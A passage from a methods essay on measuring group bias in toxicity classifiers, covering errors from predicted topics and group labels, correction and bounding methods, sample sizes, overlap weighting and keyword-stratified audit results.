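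That finding shouldn't reassure anyone auditing a toxicity classifier, because Tomar used the full labels to measure the gaps. Missing labels can do much more damage in the measurement. Suppose an auditor has 600 harmless comments from each group, with 5% of group A's and 10% of group B's wrongly flagged. Another 400 harmless comments, 40 of them flagged, come from authors whose group is unknown. If group B wrote the 40 flagged comments and group A wrote the other 360, group B's rate is 12.5 points higher than group A's. If group A wrote the 40 and group B the 360, it is 4.7 points lower.

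These cases are extreme, but they show that when a quarter of the labels are missing, we can't tell from the data alone which group fares worse. Filling in the missing labels with a dialect model replaces this uncertainty with the model's errors. It is usually better to ask a random sample of the unlabelled authors which group they belong to, and to publish the range of possible differences between groups alongside the main estimate.

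## When a model predicts the topic or language

Few auditors can pay people to read every comment, so most use a model to predict the topic or language. They then compare groups within the predicted topic or language rather than the true one. The paper by Prost and colleagues is mainly about the error this causes, and it is also the source of the formulas for the conditional gaps.

Suppose a toxicity classifier flags 30% of comments about immigration and 5% of other comments, whichever group wrote them, so the true gap on immigration is zero. A topic model picks out the immigration comments. Of those it picks from group B, 95% really are about immigration, but only 75% of those it picks from group A are. This share is the topic model's precision. If its mistakes are otherwise unrelated to flagging, the auditor measures these flag rates:

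- Group B: 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 5% = 28.75%
- Group A: 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 5% = 23.75%

The five-point gap is false because a quarter of group A's comments labeled "immigration" are about something else, and the classifier seldom flags those. The same labeling mistakes can also hide a real gap. If the classifier flagged 36.7% of the group A comments that are really about immigration, the auditor would measure 28.75% for both groups.

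This can happen even if the topic model classifies both groups' comments equally well. Suppose it correctly labels 90% of each group's immigration comments and wrongly labels 5% of each group's other comments as immigration. If immigration makes up 51% of group B's comments and 14% of group A's, the precision is 95% for group B and 75% for group A, because wrong labels are a larger share of the total when the topic is rare. Comments with the same predicted topic therefore still differ in actual topic between the groups, which the audit was supposed to prevent. The raw gap here is 9.3 points. Holding the predicted topic fixed leaves gaps of 5.0 points on immigration and 2.1 on everything else, when both should be zero.

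Epidemiologists had long assumed that adjusting for a badly measured binary confounder gives an answer between the raw figure and the true one. In *On the Nondifferential Misclassification*, Ogburn and VanderWeele proved this for measurement errors unrelated to the other variables, but showed that it can fail if an effect reverses direction between strata.

### How the error arises

A topic model can wrongly include a comment or wrongly leave one out. For a single group, let

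- p be the share of comments predicted to be on the topic that are not (1 minus precision),
- r be the share of comments on the topic that the model misses (1 minus recall),
- h, m and w be the classifier's flag rates for comments the topic model correctly includes, misses and wrongly includes.

Then

True rate = (1 − r) · h + r · m

Measured rate = (1 − p) · h + p · w

and the error for that group, the true rate minus the measured one, is

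δ = (p − r) · h + r · m − p · w.

The error in the gap is group B's δ minus group A's, so equal errors cancel. In the example, the classifier flags 30% of both missed and correctly included comments (m = h = 30%) and 5% of wrongly included ones. The formula then simplifies to p × 25 points, which is 1.25 points for group B and 6.25 for group A, and the difference between them is the false five-point gap.

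The same algebra works for false positive rates if the auditor calculates every quantity, including p and r, from harmless comments only. This restriction matters for p and r because a topic model's precision may differ between harmless and abusive comments.

### How large the error can be

If flagging is unrelated to both the true and the predicted topic, the measured gap is exactly right, but then there is no reason to hold topic fixed. Prost and colleagues then consider two more useful assumptions.

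Under the first assumption, flagging depends on the true topic but not on the topic model's prediction, as in the example. Each group's error is then p · (h − w), which lies between −p and p, so the gap is wrong by at most 2p, where p is the larger of the two groups' values. Recall doesn't affect the error because the comments the topic model missed have the same flag rate as the ones it found. The limit is 2p because the topic may raise the flag rate in one group and lower it in the other. If it raises the rate in both, the errors partly cancel and the limit is p.

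The second assumption is that flagging depends on the topic model's guess but not on the true topic. This could hold if both models react to the same keywords, such as "border". The bound is then 2r. Randomly scattered mistakes satisfy the first assumption, not the second, although Prost and colleagues offer them as an example of the second.

When neither assumption holds, the estimate can be wrong even if precision is high. With p at zero, the error is r · (m − h). The English-only filter in the earlier example kept only English comments, but it discarded 15% of the group's comments. The classifier wrongly flagged 30% of the discarded comments and 13.5% of the rest, so the error is 0.15 × 16.5, or about 2.5 percentage points.

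If we know only the model's precision and recall, the error in each group's flag rate is at most the larger of p (1 − precision) and r (1 − recall). If γ_A is the largest of these values across both groups, the measured gap is wrong by at most 2γ_A. With precision and recall of 90%, this bound is 20 percentage points, far more than most of the gaps an audit looks for. To reach it, the classifier would have to flag all of one group's missed comments and none of its wrongly included ones, and do the reverse for the other group. The bound is smaller when flag rates are low. If the classifier flags at most 30% of the comments in every category (correctly included, wrongly included and missed), the bound falls to 6 points.

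### When errors cancel

The errors can cancel within each group. The formula for δ can also be written as

δ = (p − r) · (h − w) + r · (m − w).

The first part is small if p and r are nearly equal, which means the topic model picks about the right number of comments, even if some are the wrong ones. The second part is small if the classifier flags missed and wrongly included comments at similar rates. Prost and colleagues think this is plausible because comments on obscure topics may be hard for both models to classify. If p and r differ by at most γ_B1 in each group, and m and w differ by at most ε_B1, the error in the gap is at most 2(γ_B1 + ε_B1).

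The errors can also cancel between groups even if the topic model is poor, as long as it is about equally poor for both. This requires that p and r each differ between the groups by at most γ_B2, and that group B's flag rates h, m and w all exceed group A's by the same amount, give or take ε_B2. The bound is then 2γ_B2 + 3ε_B2.

Theorem 7.1 in the paper combines all of these conditions, but its last term contains a mistake. The corrected version is

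Error in the gap ≤ 2 · min(γ_A, γ_B1, γ_B2) + ε_B2 · (2γ_A + γ_B1) + ε_B1 · γ_B2.

The printed theorem ends with γ_B1 instead of γ_B2. The term comes from a step in the proof that replaces w with m, which introduces an error of up to ε_B1. This error is multiplied by the difference in p between the two groups, which is at most γ_B2. γ_B1 bounds the difference between p and r within a group, which is irrelevant here.

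The mistake can matter when, for example, the topic model is perfect for group B but has 80% precision and 80% recall for group A. As before, both groups have flag rates of 30% on the topic and 5% elsewhere. Because p equals r in each group and the flag rates are equal, the printed formula gives an error of zero. But the auditor would measure a flag rate of 25% for group A instead of 30%. The corrected formula gives 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which matches the five-point error.

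Prost and colleagues illustrate their bounds with a fairly good topic model that has p = 0.07 and r = 0.09 in one group and p = 0.05 and r = 0.10 in the other. These values give γ_A = 0.10, γ_B1 = 0.05 and γ_B2 = 0.02. The table shows each bound when both ε values are 0.2.

| What the auditor assumes | Bound on the error in the gap | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging depends on the true topic, not the guess | 2p | 0.14 |
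| Flagging depends on the guess, not the true topic | 2r | 0.20 |
| Nothing beyond precision and recall | 2γ_A | 0.20 |
| Errors cancel within groups | 2(γ_B1 + ε_B1) | 0.50 |
| Errors cancel between groups | 2γ_B2 + 3ε_B2 | 0.64 |
| All conditions combined, corrected | Formula above | 0.094 |

The two cancellation bounds look useless here mostly because the published versions are looser than necessary. They include each ε in full, even though the ε values apply only to comments that the topic model might get wrong, which are at most a tenth of the total in this case. Multiplying each ε by the relevant p or r lowers the bounds to 0.108 and 0.066, the second of which is lower than the combined bound.

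### What the simulations add

A bound describes the worst case, so Prost and colleagues also simulated typical errors. They held the topic model's precision and recall fixed and drew the flag rates at random between 0 and 1. The 95th percentile of the error was at most about half the 2γ_A bound.

They then took the topic model from the table and drew flag rates consistent with chosen values of ε_B1 and ε_B2, 100,000 times for each setting. When they fixed one ε at 0.2 and raised the other to 0.4, the combined bound stayed just under 0.1, and the 95th percentile of the error was only 0.02 to 0.03. A bound just under 0.1 fits the corrected formula, which gives 0.098 with ε_B1 at 0.4, but not the printed one, which gives 0.11.

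These results are encouraging, but they come from simulations with no real comments, topic model or toxicity classifier. The percentiles depend on how the researchers drew the flag rates, and there is no reason to think real rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The simulations also treat precision and recall as known exactly, whereas an auditor has to estimate them from a sample. Citing 0.02 to 0.03 as the likely error in an actual audit would therefore be a mistake.

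The ε values are also hard to use in practice, because estimating them requires comments with a hand-labelled topic and a known flag decision, and an auditor who has those can estimate δ directly. The theorem is more useful for planning. It shows that differences between groups in the topic model's precision and recall matter more than its overall accuracy. Prost and colleagues give similar advice and add that they don't always recommend measuring bias through a proxy.

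### Correcting the estimate

The hand-coded sample from each group, recommended earlier for checking a model's topic labels, is also the starting point for a correction. The sample must include comments the model did not assign to the topic, because hand-coding only the assigned ones would measure the model's precision but not its recall.

The auditor should check topic labels separately for each group even if the topic model is a recent language model. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 language models the same messages in standard English and in AAE. All but one rated the AAE versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average across the 19. Törnberg didn't test topic labels, but their errors could also differ by dialect.

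In the most reliable correction, the auditor sorts each group's comments into four cells, by predicted topic and by whether the classifier flagged them. The auditor then labels a random sample from each cell and multiplies the share that is really on the topic by the cell's size. The table shows this calculation for group A in the opening example, assuming the group wrote 21,000 comments.

| Group A's comments | Number | Share really about immigration | Estimated number about immigration |
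|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted immigration, flagged | 855 | 94.7% | 810 |
| Predicted immigration, not flagged | 2,745 | 68.9% | 1,890 |
| Predicted other, flagged | 945 | 9.5% | 90 |
| Predicted other, not flagged | 16,455 | 1.3% | 210 |

The uncorrected rate is 855 out of 3,600, or 23.75%. The corrected rate is 810 + 90 flagged comments out of 3,000, or 30%. The same procedure gives 30% for group B, so the false gap disappears. The auditor should also correct the weights used to compute the stratified gap, because the topic model labels 17% of group A's comments as immigration when the true share is 14%.

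The last row needs the most labels. In a sample of 200 from that cell, the auditor would expect to find two or three comments about immigration. The corrected rate would be 31.3% if the auditor found one and 28.1% if the auditor found five.

This method makes no assumption about why the topic model errs. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, developed a more flexible version for medical audits in which most patients lack a confirmed diagnosis. They fit a regression on the labelled cases, use it to estimate each unlabelled patient's probability of disease, and average over those patients. In two real audits, this cut the variance by about half compared with using the labelled cases alone. Their formula for the true positive rate also gives the flag rate within a topic if topic replaces diagnosis. The regression must include the flag decision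 as an input, because otherwise the estimate can be wrong whenever topic and flagging are related in ways that the other inputs don't capture.

The hand-labelled sample has to be drawn the same way as the audit's sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why in the context of estimating how much of what users see breaks a platform's rules. If the language model that labels the posts makes more mistakes on risky or widely seen ones, error rates from a convenience sample would give the wrong correction.

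### Using error rates from elsewhere

Sometimes the only hand-labelled comments come from another dataset, without flag decisions. The auditor can then use matrix adjustment, which Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018), in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference*, brought to variables predicted from text. It works backwards from the number of comments that the topic model picked to the number it should have picked. Within one group, and separately for flagged and unflagged comments,

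Number on topic = (number picked − f · total) ÷ (1 − r − f),

where f is the share of off-topic comments that the topic model wrongly picks. Group A has 1,800 flagged comments, of which the model picked 855. With f at 5% and r at 10%, the formula gives (855 − 90) ÷ 0.85 = 900, the right answer. With several topics, a table of error rates takes the place of f and r, and the auditor inverts it as a matrix.

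If the topic model is barely better than guessing, the divisor is close to zero and the result is meaningless. The calculation also assumes that the topic model makes the same mistakes on flagged and unflagged comments. This is doubtful because a slur or the name of a religion may affect both the topic model and the toxicity classifier. Wood-Doughty and colleagues' formula lets the error rates vary with the outcome, but estimating those rates requires labelled comments that also have flag decisions.

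Most of the uncertainty can also come from using a small labelled sample. Lee and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounding with Large Language Model Classification*, adjusted a study of a heart scan for patients' smoking status, which a language model had predicted from clinical notes. They estimated the model's error rates from 101 hand-labelled records. The 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.87 to 0.90 when they treated those error rates as exact, and 0.60 to 0.98 when they allowed for uncertainty in them.

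Auditors who use regression have similar options. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, compared four corrections in simulations. When the mistakes in a predicted explanatory variable were related to the outcome, only multiple imputation and their own maximum-likelihood method worked. They also showed that high accuracy isn't enough, because Perspective agreed with human raters on 92% of the comments in Civil Comments, yet replacing the human labels with Perspective's produced a relationship between likes and toxicity that didn't appear with the human labels.

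More recent methods, including prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, combine a model's labels for every comment with a random hand-labelled sample. Like the four-cell method, they require no assumptions about the model's errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) proposes replacing hand labels with three or more imperfect sets of labels, such as those from different language models. The models' mistakes must be independent of each other given the true label and measured features of the text, which could include dialect. But Törnberg's models came from nine organisations and nearly all leaned the same way on AAE, so an auditor would need to check independence carefully. Egami and Shin provide tests for this. For most audits, labelling a few hundred comments by hand is probably better.

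If none of this is possible, the auditor should report the measured gap with a bound. With precision and recall of at least 90% in both groups and no category flagged more than 30% of the time, a measured gap of 5 points could reflect a true gap anywhere from −1 to 11 points, so the auditor can't tell which group fares worse.

### Why errors in the group label are different

Mistakes about topic bring comments on other topics into the comparison, but each comment still counts towards the right group. When comments are assigned to the wrong group, each group's measured rate is partly based on the other group's comments.

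Mistakes about group can only shrink the measured gap if they are otherwise unrelated to flagging. Suppose the true flagging rates are 9% and 4%, and 80% of the comments assigned to each group really belong to it. The auditor then measures 8% and 5%, so the gap falls from 5 points to 3. Under the same assumption, mistakes about topic can create a gap where none exists, as in the opening example.

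Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, measured the shrinkage with real data. They used ten tools to predict race or gender from names, and checked the race predictions against the self-reported race of 19,998 North Carolina voters. Treating the predictions as true understated the gap between white and Black voters in Democratic registration by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool. Weighting each voter by the predicted probabilities, a common remedy, did worse in this test, understating the gap by 58% to 81%.

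BIRDiE, a method that models race and the outcome together, came within 0.012 of the true gap of 0.529. It assumes that the outcome is unrelated to a person's name once race and location are known. That may be reasonable for party registration, but the equivalent assumption fails for an audit that infers group from dialect, because the toxicity classifier and the dialect model take the same words as input. The measured gap could then be larger than the true one.

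Missing predictions can exaggerate a gap too. One of the tools, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, gave no usable answer for half of the voters, and it answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. If Pipal and colleagues had used only the voters it labelled, they would have overstated the 4.3-year age gap between white and Black voters by 6 years.

An auditor may have flag decisions in one dataset and group labels in another, with only indirect clues such as location connecting them. Usually, more than one value of the gap between groups then fits the data. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) proved this in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* and showed how to compute the full range of possible gaps. For example, if group B writes half of the comments from a district and the classifier flags 10% of all comments there, group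 B's flag rate could be anything from 0% to 20%. More informative clues narrow the range. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) gives conditions under which two simple estimates lie on either side of the true gap, but checking those conditions requires some comments with known group labels.

An auditor who can collect reliable labels for only one of the two variables should usually choose demographic group. Annotators can correct a predicted topic later by reading the comment, but they usually can't tell the writer's group from the text.

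## Sample size, uncertainty and groups that share no topics

To judge each topic separately, an auditor needs enough labelled comments from both groups on every topic. With ten topics, that can mean more than 20,000 comments. Estimating only the average gap across topics takes far fewer. If one group never discusses a topic, the auditor can't compare the groups on it, however large the sample.

### How many comments a comparison needs

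Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for surgeons planning clinical studies, give a standard formula for comparing two proportions. If the groups' false positive rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, each group needs

n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

non-toxic comments. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a gap when there is none. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap of the stated size. For rates of 5% and 8%,

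n = [1.96 × 0.3486 + 0.842 × 0.3480]² ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,060.

An audit of two groups on ten topics needs 20 samples of this size, or about 21,000 comments. Detecting a smaller gap takes much larger samples, and to tell 5% from 6.5%, the auditor needs about 3,780 comments per group on each topic.

An audit of missed abuse needs even more labels, because only toxic comments count towards the sample. If 8% of comments are toxic, an auditor has to label about 13,250 random comments to find 1,060 toxic ones for each group in each topic, or 265,000 across two groups and ten topics. Oversampling high-scoring comments finds toxic ones faster, but the toxic comments that the classifier misses have low scores.

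*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows that the most efficient split between two groups can be uneven. Here it would be 45% to 55%, which requires only about 1% fewer comments than an even split. But if the auditor samples at random and group B writes a tenth of the comments on a topic, the comparison takes about 6,900 non-toxic comments instead of 2,100.

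Singh and colleagues also let the auditor test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance rather than zero. With a tolerance of 1 point, a true gap of 3 points exceeds it by only 2, so each group needs about 2,400 comments per topic. A company that wants to show its classifier is fair should reverse the test, so that the classifier passes only if the data rule out a gap above the tolerance. Otherwise it could pass because the company collected too few comments to detect such a gap.

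An auditor needs the 21,000 comments only to test each topic separately. If the gap is about 3 points on every topic and the groups have similar topic mixes, 106 comments per group on each topic are enough to detect the average gap with 80% power. The chance of detecting the gap on any particular topic would then be only about 14%. An auditor with a small budget can therefore report a stratified gap, but usually can't say which topics it comes from.

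### Intervals that allow for repeat authors

These calculations assume that comments are independent, but comments by the same person are not. Someone who uses a reclaimed slur in every post may get a false flag every time. If each author contributes m comments, and ρ is the correlation between flags on the same author's comments, the effective sample size is the number of comments divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten comments per author and a correlation of 0.1, 1,060 comments give about as much information as 560 independent ones.

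A bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to measure how much the result varies, can account for this if it resamples authors rather than posts.

1. Within each group and topic, draw authors at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Take all of each author's comments on that topic, and count them twice if the author comes up twice.
2. Recompute the false positive rates, the gap on each topic and the stratified gap.
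3. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

If many authors write about several topics, the auditor should resample authors once per group and include each sampled author's comments on every topic. The auditor should also recompute any weights or label corrections estimated from the same data in each resample. Pfohl and colleagues kept their weights fixed across 10,000 resamples, so their intervals leave out the uncertainty in the weights.

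*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable in very small samples. If the classifier flags none of a group's 40 comments on a topic, every resample also contains no flags, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives an interval from 0% to 8.8%.

### Testing for a gap, and for differences between topics

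In the earlier example, with gaps of 1 point on everyday comments and 6 points on the contested topic, the stratified gap was 4.5 points when weighted by group B's topic mix. If all 2,000 comments are independent, the 95% interval for that gap is 0.7 to 8.3 points.

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which accompanies the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, gave a p-value of about 2.5% for the same data. It works well even with many strata that each contain few comments, but it also assumes that comments are independent. If having several comments from the same author nearly doubles the variance, as in the calculation above, the p-value rises to about 10%. Published audits, including a well-known AAE study covered in the next section, also contain testing mistakes.

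A second test checks whether the gap differs between topics. Let d be the gap on a topic, s its standard error, and d̄ the average gap with each topic weighted by 1/s². Then

Q = Σ (d − d̄)² ÷ s².

If the true gap is the same in every topic, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of topics minus one. In the example, the two gaps have standard errors of 1.1 and 2.7 points. Q is 2.9 and the p-value is 9%, so even a sixfold difference between the gaps could be due to chance. The same test on odds ratios gives a p-value of about 90%, so the auditor should choose the scale in advance.

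### Testing many topics at once

An auditor who tests ten topics separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent and there are no real gaps. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which means testing each topic at 0.5%. Keeping 80% power then requires about 1,800 comments per group on each topic, or 36,000 in all. It's usually better to choose beforehand the stratified gap as the main test and apply the correction only to the results for single topics.

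It also helps to decide in advance which findings would matter. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a method for tracing a drop in a model's performance to particular subgroups. Before the search begins, a domain expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the smallest change worth reporting.

Partial pooling with a hierarchical model makes better use of small samples. The model estimates the gap on each topic by combining that topic's own data with the average over all topics, and it relies more on the average when the topic has few comments. For example, if a topic has a measured gap of 12 points with a standard error of 5, the average gap is 3 points, and true gaps vary between topics with a standard deviation of 2, then the topic's own data get a weight of 2² ÷ (2² + 5²), or 14%, and the estimate falls from 12 points to 4.2.

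*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) found that a hierarchical logistic regression gave more stable estimates than raw rates for sparse combinations of attributes such as race and gender. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 observations. Much of that reliability comes from other groups' data, so it depends on the groups being similar. If the classifier performs very poorly on group B's comments about one small topic, partial pooling will make its performance there look ordinary. The auditor should report the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and collect more comments where the two differ widely.

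### Why small samples exaggerate differences

Audits with many groups often summarise the results by the spread between groups, such as the difference between the highest and lowest false positive rates. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that the usual measures of spread are too high on average, because random error pushes the measured rates apart even when the true rates are equal. If ten groups each have 200 harmless comments and a true false positive rate of 5%, the highest and lowest measured rates will typically differ by nearly 5 percentage points.

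For the variance between groups, the size of the error is known:

Expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

The auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. This correction is not enough with an ordinary bootstrap, because resampling adds a second layer of random error. Lum and colleagues therefore derived a "double-corrected" estimate that subtracts both. They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups averaging 50 observations each. The table shows how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance.

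| Simulated groups | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal performance, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal performance, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal performance, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction can change a conclusion. For a model that predicted income from census data, the uncorrected intervals for the differences in true positive rate by race and by age excluded zero, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The published formula assumes independent observations, so an auditor with many comments per author would have to adapt it.

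Stratifying makes the problem worse because it divides the same comments among more cells. An auditor who moves from 10 topics to 40 will probably find a larger spread even if the classifier treats everyone alike. Yee and colleagues used these spread measures to compare keywords in their Twitter audit, where "afghanistan" had only 197 tweets. They gave no intervals for the spread because the correction applies to rates and they measured AUCs.

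### Topics that only one group discusses

Overlap means that each stratum contains enough text from every group being compared. The example below adds a third topic, the politics of the country many members of group B come from.

| Non-toxic comments | Group A wrote | Wrongly flagged | Group B wrote | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 800 | 16 (2%) | 300 | 9 (3%) |
| Immigration | 200 | 24 (12%) | 400 | 72 (18%) |
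| Home-country politics | 2 | 0 | 300 | 75 (25%) |
| All | 1,002 | 40 (4.0%) | 1,000 | 156 (15.6%) |

Weighted by group B's topic mix, the stratified gap is 10.2 points. If the classifier had flagged one of group A's two comments on home-country politics, the gap would be −4.8 points. The result depends almost entirely on two comments, so the data can't support this comparison. The auditor has three main alternatives, each suited to a different question.

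| Approach | Gap | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the topic | 3.9 points | How much worse does group B fare on the topics that both groups discuss? |
| Merge it with immigration | 6.7 points | How much worse does group B fare within everyday talk and within politics as a whole? |
| Weight towards the shared region | 3.0 points | How much worse does group B fare on the kinds of comments that both groups commonly write? |

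Dropping the topic is the easiest option to explain, but it discards 30% of group B's harmless comments and nearly half of the group's false positives. Merging topics keeps those comments, but brings back the composition effect that the audit was supposed to remove. If home-country politics is harder to classify than immigration regardless of who is writing, that difficulty will look like worse treatment of group B in the merged stratum.

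The third approach is the scheme mentioned earlier that favours topics both groups write about. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, designed it to explain why a model performs worse on new data than on its training data, but it also works for two groups. If a and b are the shares of each group's comments on a topic, the topic's weight is proportional to

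a · b ÷ (a + b).

Everyday comments get 62% of the weight, immigration 38% and home-country politics about 0.6%. If the classifier had flagged one of group A's two comments on home-country politics, the gap would have fallen only from 3.0 to 2.7 points.

When there are many covariates, the auditor can train a model to predict which group wrote each comment from the comment's topic, length, month and other covariates. Each comment's weight is then the probability that it came from the other group, adjusted for the groups' sizes, so comments that are easy to attribute get little weight. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared region and found that their conclusions changed little.

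Their method also splits the raw gap of 11.6 points into three parts:

- 1.8 points from moving group A's comments from their own topic mix to the shared mix, at group A's error rates
- 3.0 points from the difference in error rates on the shared mix
- 6.8 points from moving group B's comments from the shared mix to their own, at group B's error rates.

The last part is the largest, and most of it comes from home-country politics. Not all of it should be called a composition effect, because two comments from group A are too few to tell whether the classifier makes as many mistakes on anyone's comments about that country or only on group B's. The audit should report group B's 25% false positive rate on that topic separately, without calculating a gap between the groups, and state what share of group B's comments the comparison leaves out.

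Narrower topics reduce the overlap between groups, so an audit with hundreds of topic clusters may compare the groups only where they write most alike and miss the topics where one group has the most comments removed.

### Auditors who can only query the model

Outside auditors can often reach a classifier only through a service that limits or charges for queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BAFA, a method that estimates the difference in AUC between two groups and tries to learn as much as possible from each query.

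1. The auditor starts with a pool of comments that already have group and toxicity labels, and gets the classifier's scores for a few of them.
2. The auditor trains two small language models to reproduce those scores closely. One makes the AUC gap over the pool as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. Their two gaps form an interval.
3. The auditor queries the classifier on the 16 comments where the two models disagree most, then retrains both. The interval narrows as this repeats, and its midpoint is the estimate.

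The first test of BAFA used about 50,000 comments from Civil Comments and a classifier deliberately biased by training it on altered labels. The true AUC gap was about 0.14. The table shows how many queries it took for the average error over 20 runs to first fall below a target. In the second test, GPT-4.1-mini guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

| Test | Target error | BAFA | Stratified random sampling |
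|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Civil Comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold reduction in queries in the first row is the best case. On Civil Comments, BAFA first reached the target error at 144 queries, but its average error was still 0.020 at 250 queries, which is not well below the target. The intervals are a bigger concern. They contained the true gap 95.4% of the time on Civil Comments but only 33.3% of the time on the biographies, where the small models differed most from the system under audit. An audit of a commercial system would be more like the biographies test, so the auditor shouldn't treat the interval as a 95% confidence interval.

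"Stratified" in this study means sampling by group and toxicity label, so neither method holds topic fixed. To estimate the gap separately on ten topics to within 0.02, BAFA would need about 1,440 queries if every topic behaved like the full pool. Random sampling would need almost 60,000, more than the pool contains. An auditor who wants only the average gap across topics can accept a larger error on each topic, because independent errors partly cancel. At an error of 0.05 per topic, BAFA would need about 800 queries. But the small models could make the same mistake on every topic, and averaging wouldn't remove it. Hartmann and colleagues did not test either design.

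BAFA also reduces the number of classifier queries but not the number of labels, because it needs group and toxicity labels for the whole pool before it starts. A stratified version would also need topic labels. For most toxicity audits, paying people to label comments probably costs more than querying the classifier, so BAFA is most useful for repeated audits on the same labelled pool, for instance after each model update.

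## What audits that held topic, keyword or difficulty fixed have found

When auditors have held topic, keyword or difficulty fixed, the gap between groups has usually shrunk but not disappeared. The evidence is limited, because none of the four audits from 2019 to 2022 described here compared two groups' false positive rates within topics, and neither did a large 2025 audit of commercial services. Each held something else fixed or measured something other than the classifier's mistakes. The results of the four older audits don't describe current systems, so those audits are most useful as lessons in how to design one.

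### One keyword at a time

Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which weighs words and short phrases, on each of five public sets of labelled tweets, ranging in size from 6,909 to 91,951 tweets. They ran the five classifiers on tweets by people who write mostly in one dialect, according to the neighbourhood-based dialect model described earlier. These included 1.1 million "black-aligned" tweets and 14.5 million "white-aligned" ones.

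The audit first compared flag rates over all the tweets, then repeated the comparison using only tweets that contain a particular word, either the n-word spelled with a final "-a" or the b-word. For two of the classifiers, the table gives the flag rates for black-aligned and white-aligned tweets and the ratio between them.

| Classifier and label | All tweets | With the n-word | With the b-word |
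|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000-tweet classifier: hate speech | 4.9% v 1.9% (2.57) | 57.8% v 64.5% (0.90) | 1.7% v 1.5% (1.15) |
| 25,000-tweet classifier: offensive | 17.3% v 6.5% (2.65) | 41.8% v 34.7% (1.20) | 98.8% v 99.1% (1.00) |
| 92,000-tweet classifier: hate speech | 11.1% v 6.1% (1.81) | 91.2% v 93.0% (0.98) | 7.4% v 2.7% (2.73) |
| 92,000-tweet classifier: abusive | 17.8% v 8.0% (2.24) | 8.6% v 6.7% (1.30) | 92.5% v 96.8% (0.96) |

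When a keyword is held fixed, the ratio for the hate-speech label falls from 2.57 to 0.90 or 1.15 in the 25,000-tweet classifier, depending on the word, but rises from 1.81 to 2.73 in the 92,000-tweet classifier with the b-word. Each classifier also has a second label for bad tweets, and both classifiers put one label or the other on more than 99% of the tweets with either word, whatever the dialect. The 2.73 therefore reflects a difference in which of the two labels the tweets got. That difference would matter on a site that punishes hate speech more severely than other abuse, but not on a site that removes both.

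Most of the gap comes from tweets that the keyword tests left out. Only about 4% of the black-aligned tweets contain either word. If no tweet contains both, the published figures imply that the 25,000-tweet classifier flags 19% of the remaining black-aligned tweets and 8% of the remaining white-aligned ones. The groups' different use of the two words accounts for about 3 of the 13.8 points in the raw gap.

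Holding a keyword fixed controls only weakly for topic, since a tweet with the b-word can be about a former girlfriend or a broken phone. The groups may also use the same word differently. Davidson and colleagues expected the n-word to be more hostile when white people used it. If so, an accurate classifier should flag white-aligned tweets with the word more often.

For that reason, the classifier could be biased against Black authors even with a ratio of 0.90. Suppose that 5% of the black-aligned tweets with the n-word are actually hateful, compared with 30% of the white-aligned ones, and that the classifier catches them all. Its false positive rate is then (57.8 − 5) ÷ 95, or 56%, for black-aligned tweets and (64.5 − 30) ÷ 70, or 49%, for white-aligned ones, even though it flags black-aligned tweets less often. Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so we can't tell from the study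 whether this happened.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. Across all tweets, the classifier trained on 92,000 tweets labelled 17.8% of the black-aligned and 8.0% of the white-aligned ones "abusive". If no more than 3% of either group's tweets are abusive, the false positive rate for this label is at least 15.3% for black-aligned tweets and at most 8.2% for white-aligned ones. This is better evidence of unequal errors than any of the keyword results, though it depends on the estimate holding for both groups.

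### A t-value of 121

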